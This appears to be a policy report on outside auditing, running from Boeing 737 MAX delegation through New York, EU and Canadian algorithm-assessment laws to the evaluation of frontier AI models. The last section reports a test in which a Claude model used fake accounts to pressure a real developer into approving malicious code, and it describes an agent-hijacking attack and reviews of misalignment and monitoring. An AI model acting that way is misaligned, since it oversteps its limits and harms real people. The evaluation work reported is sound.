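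The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the result of an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. They found several occasions when Boeing's representatives knew something important about MCAS and, as far as the staff could establish, did not tell the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test.
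- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Both problems were central to the crashes.

Not all of this broke the rules, because representatives often had no duty to pass such information on. Braithwaite's scheme includes a duty to report bad news, but the FAA gave Boeing's representatives the power to approve designs without such a duty.

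In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA was in a poor position to notice. It originally delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, but by November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated those too. An international panel of aviation authorities counted 45 staff in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, or about one for every 33 representatives. Only six of the 45 were senior engineers. The panel thought that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS.

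Having FAA staff do more of the work would not have solved everything, though. The committee's staff also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. Ayres and Braithwaite warned about this kind of capture, which can also affect a regulator that does its own inspections.

The investigation drew on about 600,000 pages of records, so its account of who knew what is well supported. Because it didn't cover delegation at other manufacturers, it doesn't show whether Boeing's problems were typical.

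### The defence of delegation, and the reforms

Delegation predates the crashes by more than half a century, and aviation authorities in other countries use it too. The FAA did not have enough staff to do the work itself. In 2018 four American manufacturers handled about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for the US Congress. The safety record was also excellent, with one passenger death on American airlines in roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018, when the new system was in full operation.

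That record is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts only American airlines, so it leaves out the two MAX crashes even though the FAA had certified the plane. It also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. But the staffing argument is hard to rebut. An office of 45 people could not have replaced 1,500 representatives, and hiring enough engineers with the same knowledge of Boeing's designs would have taken years. The more practical criticism is that the FAA delegated the riskiest parts of the design and let Boeing choose the representatives and control their contact with the agency.

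Congress took roughly this view in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Some members wanted to scrap company-wide delegation, but the aviation magazine Flying (2021) reported that it survived in a compromise. The act made it unlawful to put undue pressure on the representatives. According to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office, it also made the FAA responsible for approving and removing them. The FAA could no longer delegate work on critical features such as flight controls until it had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. Elias adds that the act repealed two 2018 provisions that had pushed the agency to certify faster, partly by delegating as much as it could.

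Other parts of the act addressed the gap between the representatives and the agency. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020) lists FAA safety advisers for the representatives, an expert review of Boeing, and an audit of each manufacturer's unit at least once every seven years. Seven years is a long interval, given how much the division of work on the 737 MAX changed in less than five.

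The expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation against representatives harder, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay. The FAA has since begun to delegate more again. It took over the final sign-off of each finished 737 MAX after the crashes, but in September 2025 it started letting Boeing do this in alternate weeks.

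AI regulators, like the FAA, are likely to have fewer staff and less knowledge than the companies they oversee, and they may also end up relying on those companies' employees. If they do, the Boeing case supports giving those employees a way to report directly to the regulator and a legal duty to use it. It does not show that private auditors would have done better, because none took the FAA's place.

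### Why the comparison with AI is imperfect

The Gujarat reforms depended on measurements that someone else could repeat. The dust limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and methods. If an auditor's results repeatedly differed widely from the colleges' results, the auditor was probably careless or lying.

Two honest auditors of an AI system can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The hiring tool picks exactly those 80 people. An auditor who compares selection rates will report a large gap, 50% against 30%. An auditor who compares the shares of qualified men and women picked will report no gap, because both shares are 100%. A repeat check would flag a disagreement even though neither auditor did anything wrong, and a bonus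 for accuracy would reward auditors for guessing which measure the checker prefers. Lawmakers would have to choose a measure before copying this part of the experiment.

AI systems also change faster than factories or aircraft. A college could return to the same chimney ten days later, but the maker of a hiring tool may have updated it by then. The second assessor would need a saved copy of the version the first one tested. Aircraft designs normally stay fixed unless the manufacturer applies to change them. Even so, Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016. The FAA officials who agreed that month to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not learn of the change until after the first crash. An AI developer may make similarly important changes every few weeks.

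Random assignment is easier when there are many interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, and each audit took a few days. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI developers with complicated systems, but would also give auditor and client more time to grow close.

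Failures in the older industries also became visible eventually. Investigators recovered the flight recorders, and surgeons could see the ruptured implants. But job applicants usually don't find out that a biased AI tool ranked them too low, so a poor AI assessor could keep issuing certificates for much longer before anyone had a reason to check its work.

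## Have laws that require assessments of algorithms worked?

Three assessment requirements already in force offer some direct evidence. New York City requires employers to get an outside audit of certain hiring tools. The EU requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit, and can fine them for breaking the underlying rules. Canada's federal departments must score their own automated systems and ask other experts to review those with higher scores. All three requirements have produced assessments, and New York's audits clearly found disparities. There is much less evidence that anyone changed a harmful system as a result.

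### How New York's bias audit works

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

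The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not have a job with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

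American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might sue under discrimination law.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticised the required measures for not matching how employers use the tools. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

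Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, the tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, the only group with a ratio below 0.8. They are about 0.7% of the applicants in the table, so an auditor could have omitted them.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a study in which 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

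The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have emailed their notices to candidates or put the audit somewhere hard to find. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell how many of these employers are breaking the law. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell students, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

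The researchers wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law affected where this employer used the tools, but it did not improve them.

### What the published audits found

*Null Compliance* looked at 386 impact ratios and found only nine below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The second share is higher partly because an audit can contain more than twenty ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted. The low ratios all involved race, or race combined with sex.

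The unpublished audits may well show worse results. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers couldn't establish why. Employers have a financial motive to withhold bad results, because the maximum penalty under the law is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

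Even the published ratios are often uncertain because applicants don't have to state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could shift a group's selection rate:

- lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)
- highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

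Suppose the tool in the earlier example had also assessed 25 people of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 125 = 32%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Under deliberately extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the impact ratios could really have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

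Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. About 16% of the reports used "test data" rather than records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had produced the scores with a random-number function. Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer's audit may include little or no data on its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide much of this, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

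No study has shown that discrimination fell. Researchers have no baseline because they don't know which employers use the tools or how the tools performed before the law.

### Enforcement in New York

The city gave the job to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department's commissioner at the time told the city council that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department therefore relied mainly on complaints, which worked poorly because applicants seldom know enough about a hiring tool to complain.

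The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

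The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff read public documents from the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence and the data. The department had rarely consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that employers were widely ignoring the law. That second reason is weak, because under null compliance there would be little such evidence either way. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, performs these bias audits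 and would probably gain from stricter enforcement.)

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine became commissioner in January 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under him. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the new leadership started by targeting hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Levine's *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), a speech mainly about pricing and wages, rejects disclosure as the answer to large imbalances of power and calls for clear prohibitions instead. Local Law 144 relies almost entirely on disclosure, and it is not yet clear how much of the department's new capacity will go into enforcing the law.

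### Yearly audits of the largest platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance every year. The audit covers all the company's main duties under the act, including those on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see.

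The auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance" (quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024), a financial auditing term for high but not complete confidence. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists the three possible opinions as "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to say what it will do and justify any refusal, a step with no equivalent in New York's law.

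*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes the European Commission's draft rules for these audits, which also borrowed from accounting. Auditors were to consider three risks: that the platform breaks a rule (inherent risk), that its own controls miss the breach (control risk) and that the auditor misses it too (detection risk). Financial auditors often multiply the three. With invented figures of 40%, 25% and 10%, the chance of an undetected breach is 1%. If the controls turn out to be useless, the control risk rises to 100%. To bring the chance back down to 1%, the auditor must then test much harder, cutting the detection risk to 2.5%.

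Auditing under the EU's Digital Services Act works best for specific duties. An auditor can check whether a platform offers a feed that doesn't rely on profiling its users. It is much harder to judge whether a platform has done enough about "systemic risks" to elections or fundamental rights, because the act sets no measurable threshold. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) proposes making such audits more concrete through legal analysis of content samples. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which studied the first published audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, argues for auditing the platforms' algorithms to strengthen the checks.

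EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest in the first round, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both are among the four largest accounting firms. The act forbids fees that depend on the result and bars auditors that sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reforms. Before the first reports appeared, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* warned that traditional firms might reduce the work to standard procedures, with tight deadlines and layers of subcontractors.

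The audits did not prompt the Commission's first big cases. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in April 2024, and platforms published the first audits only towards the end of 2024. The reports may have helped at later stages, but the Commission can demand data and documents itself, so it doesn't need a negative audit opinion to act. This makes a weak audit less dangerous in the EU than in New York, where the agency rarely investigated further.

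### Canada's algorithmic impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds federal institutions but not private companies. Before using an automated system to make or support decisions about people, a department must complete an online questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It has about 80 questions, according to *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023). The answers produce one score for the system's risks and another for how well the department manages them.

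The risk score places the system in one of four levels, divided at 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for managing risk, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. Suppose a system for assessing benefit claims scores 55%, which is level III. Good answers about risk management would cut this to about 47%, which is level II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, so a department's answers about itself can remove that requirement.

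Peer review of higher-scoring systems offers some protection against generous answers. Since amendments in 2023, departments have also had to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launching the system. This is better timing than in New York, where the public can see an audit only if the employer decides the law applies.

The quality of the assessments is open to doubt. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. It also found that several yes-or-no questions called for subjective judgement, such as whether the stakes were very high. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes, though, that the form also asks officials to describe the system's output and the context of the decision. In that study, students completed one of three impact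 assessments, including Canada's, for an imagined AI system. Some changed their view of its risks, which suggests that completing an assessment can make people think about risks, at least in a classroom.

It is harder to establish how many departments have complied with the directive. Published assessments are easy to count, but calculating a completion rate also requires a list of every system that needs an assessment. The federal government's new AI register could help supply that list, although *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) criticises the register for what it omits and obscures. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed risk framework for Canada, so any earlier count would have missed many of them. There is little evidence on whether a high score has ever led a department to abandon a system.

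### The three duties compared

| | New York City | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the duty applies? | The employer, in practice | The Commission, mainly from user numbers | The department, under the directive |
| Who assesses? | An outside auditor paid by the employer or vendor | An outside auditor paid by the platform | The department, with peer review at higher levels |
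| What are the criteria? | A fixed formula with no pass mark | Legal duties, some precise and some vague | A scored questionnaire |
| What can the public see? | A summary on the employer's website | The report, without confidential parts | The assessment and peer review findings |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing under this law | Recommendations that the platform must answer | Stricter safeguards, set by the level |
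| Who enforces it? | A city agency, mostly after complaints | The Commission, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | The government itself |

New York has the most precise criteria, so outsiders could recalculate its results and expose their weaknesses. But those criteria cover only a small part of what can go wrong with a hiring tool, while Canada's questionnaire covers a much wider range of harms.

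### Can companies define themselves out of an audit duty?

Critics of Local Law 144 say that its narrow definition of a hiring tool lets employers avoid the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies to an employer that interviews only the applicants whom the tool ranks highest, but not to one that gives the same tool's ranking exactly the same weight as a manager's opinion, even if the tool is biased.

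Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* warned of this problem while the city was still writing the rules. The law firm Fisher Phillips confirms in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that the law does not cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

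So the critics are right about what the law permits. The number of employers that have used the loophole is unknown. Some of the 23 employers that told researchers the law did not apply to them may use no such tool, and companies that answer researchers' letters may not be typical.

Rules in the EU and Canada offer two possible ways to close the gap. The European Commission decides which platforms must have an audit, so a platform cannot avoid one by describing itself differently. Canada's directive covers systems that assist human judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot avoid an assessment by adding a human to the process. The EU AI Act is closer to New York's law because it lets providers decide that a listed system is not high-risk, but they must register that decision, which gives authorities a list of claims to check.

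### The case for starting with a weak law

Defenders of early laws argue that these laws create data and skills even if they catch few offenders. New York provides some support for this. Gerchick and colleagues found eleven firms conducting audits and published a dataset of the results, which other researchers can now use. They could measure missing data because the law required auditors to report it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their company analysed the audits and built software to help employers comply, and they offer lessons for other cities and states. Their company sells such work, but it did build the software and gain the experience.

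The benefit depends on lawmakers using what they learn, and in the meantime the audits can mislead people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Some skills may also not transfer, because dividing one selection rate by another does little to prepare someone to audit a frontier developer.

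Some fixes would be cheap. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. That would stop companies from quietly replacing a bad result, but it would not identify employers that should have had an audit and didn't. To find them, the city could require employers that use hiring software but claim the law doesn't cover them to file a short explanation.

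## Who checks the most capable AI models, and how much can they establish?

A New York bias audit compares selection rates for one hiring tool. Assessors of the general-purpose model underneath such a tool must answer much broader questions, such as whether the model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or might act against its developer's instructions. They have no agreed formula for answering these questions. The developer's own staff do most of the checking, and outsiders see as much as the developer or the law allows.

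### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. Article 55 gives the provider four duties:

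- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against theft and attack.

A provider can fulfil all four without an outside assessor. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, requires more of companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties, while one that does not sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

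Signatories promise that qualified, independent evaluators will test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The company sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release and includes the evaluators' findings as far as confidentiality allows. The code has two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through the full procedure.
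- The company searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception spares companies a new outside test for every small update, but the company makes the comparison itself. The second could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce, and a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to make its call for evaluators attractive. The AI Office can question a company's claim to either exception, but usually only after the company has relied on it.

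Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise about outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the four duties in Article 55, but because it didn't sign, it can do so with internal tests alone.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. The AI Office can demand documents from a provider. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the provider is complying, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an interface or more direct access, such as to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw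 it, and can impose fines on the same scale as those for breaking the high-risk rules.

Four months is too short to judge how well the AI Office uses these powers, and providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The public may also hear little about the Office's early work, because it can request documents and negotiate changes in private. A lack of published decisions would therefore not mean that the Office had done nothing.

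### Testing by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, test models mainly under voluntary agreements with developers, although the US government has recently pressed for access to models before their release. Because both are government bodies, they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that few private testers have.

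In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a web browser. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the AI could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI had given the institute material that ordinary users never see, including versions of the models without some of their safeguards.

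Outside testers are most convincing when they find a fault like this, because the developer can reproduce the attack and nobody has to trust the tester's judgement. They find it much harder to establish that a model is safe.

One of the British institute's tests illustrates the difference. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious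 Code* (2026).

A fault in nine of 43 runs (21%) is plainly a serious problem. But even if all 43 runs had gone well, the institute could have said only, with the usual 95% confidence, that the model misbehaves less than about 6.7% of the time. A model that misbehaves at that rate has a one-in-twenty chance of completing 43 runs without a fault (0.933⁴³ ≈ 0.05). For a model that people use millions of times a day, even one failure in ten thousand could matter.

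The incident also shows that a test can cause harm. The institute published an account of it in August 2026 and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

### What private evaluators get to see

Some private organisations also test frontier models. One is METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. In its published reviews of Anthropic's models, METR usually states what evidence it had, so readers can compare how much an evaluator can conclude from different kinds of access.

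In June 2026, before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model through an interface on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed in METR's evaluations. METR had too few sufficiently hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It thought the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic before giving a confident answer.

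For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had interface access for ten business days and could read the model's written reasoning. METR still relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It worked without pay. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

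METR also does assessments that aren't tied to a single release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Such agents can cause harm before the public gets a model, so a check at release may come too late. Meta's participation shows that a company can refuse the EU's code and still accept some outside scrutiny, though the company can end that arrangement.

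METR gained much deeper access to Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic and other companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced "employee-like" access for a METR team. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

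### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers. In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

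Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the rest. The third of the eight claims is that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately hostile training, how it trained the models in question, and its tests of the finished models. According to Anthropic, each argument shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

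Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of four arguments had a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if a single mistake, such as misunderstanding how the models behave outside tests, would undermine all of them, the chance would stay near 30%. An outside reviewer therefore has to examine how the arguments depend on each other, as well as whether each is plausible.

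In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. They worked before the new access began and saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they took most of its facts on trust. They described their review as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

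The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that outside reviewers can add something even when they see only one extra document.

METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. If the risk is low because the models lack certain abilities, it may rise with each more capable model, and any claim that the risk is still low would then depend much more on the same arguments about training and monitoring.

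The review also shows why a law must specify exactly what an assessor has to determine. On the same evidence, Anthropic would pass a test of whether the risk is probably low but fail a test of whether the company has *demonstrated* that the risk is low. Companies would prefer the first test. It has some merit, since an assessor should use everything it knows, including facts that the company left out. But it also lets a company benefit from a poor report whenever the reviewers happen to have reassuring evidence of their own.

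METR (2026) had reached a similar result in May, when it examined Anthropic's argument that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response to the criticism.

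Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after receiving its comments. Veto rights still make such reviews harder to interpret as a group, because the public might never learn of one that a company blocked.

### How deeper access changed the findings

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper examination, this time of how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, and that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated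 progress. Anthropic attributed the decision to what it expected from future models, so the timing does not prove that METR's review caused it.

| METR's review | Evidence from Anthropic | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, other internal material, staff interviews | It agreed that the risk was very low |
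| June 2026, Mythos 5 | Access through an interface and a little extra information | The model probably could not automate long research projects, but its upper limit was unknown |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report only | The risk was probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated research | The private risk report and extensive internal data | The risk had been low, but the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

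The first entry comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had more access for that review than it did in October 2026, although the later models were far more capable. Its access varied with what Anthropic had agreed to for each assessment and did not increase steadily with the potential danger.

Deeper access also made the results harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions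 and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's case for this arrangement is that some information would help criminals or competitors, so a trusted evaluator should study it and publish a reasoned conclusion. A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and everyone could judge whether the evaluator had done a good job.

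Both sides have a point, but the November redactions did particular harm, because readers learn most from seeing evidence when its meaning is uncertain. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. A regulator with access to the full version could at least check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's secrets to a competitor.

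### Four levels of assurance

Two reviews can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026 so that auditors could state how much confidence readers should have in a review's conclusion.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a single system. The paper described this as the best that AI auditing had achieved so far and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI generally. At level 2, the auditor sees more internal information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommended this as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge.

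At level 3, the auditor takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examines more of its systems and procedures. The auditor could rule out serious deception only at level 4. The paper recommended research and trials to make levels 3 and 4 feasible.

The levels also require different amounts of the auditor's time. An evaluator can test one model in a couple of weeks, but judging a company's security, internal use of AI and safety decisions requires prolonged contact with its staff. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews, with automatic monitoring in between.

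METR's ten-day check of Mythos 5.1 fits level 1 fairly well. The team inside Anthropic's offices is probably closer to level 2, since it can question staff and use internal tools. It does not reach level 4, because Anthropic still controls the offices, computers and records, and a determined company could presumably hide something from six visitors.

### Seeing the model but not the company

An evaluator who can only send questions to a model sees its answers but not how the developer trained it, what went wrong in earlier tests or what employees worry about. With access to the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds), an evaluator could also examine the model's inner workings or remove its safeguards. Records and interviews can show how the company uses and monitors the model, and some of the most serious risks depend on this.

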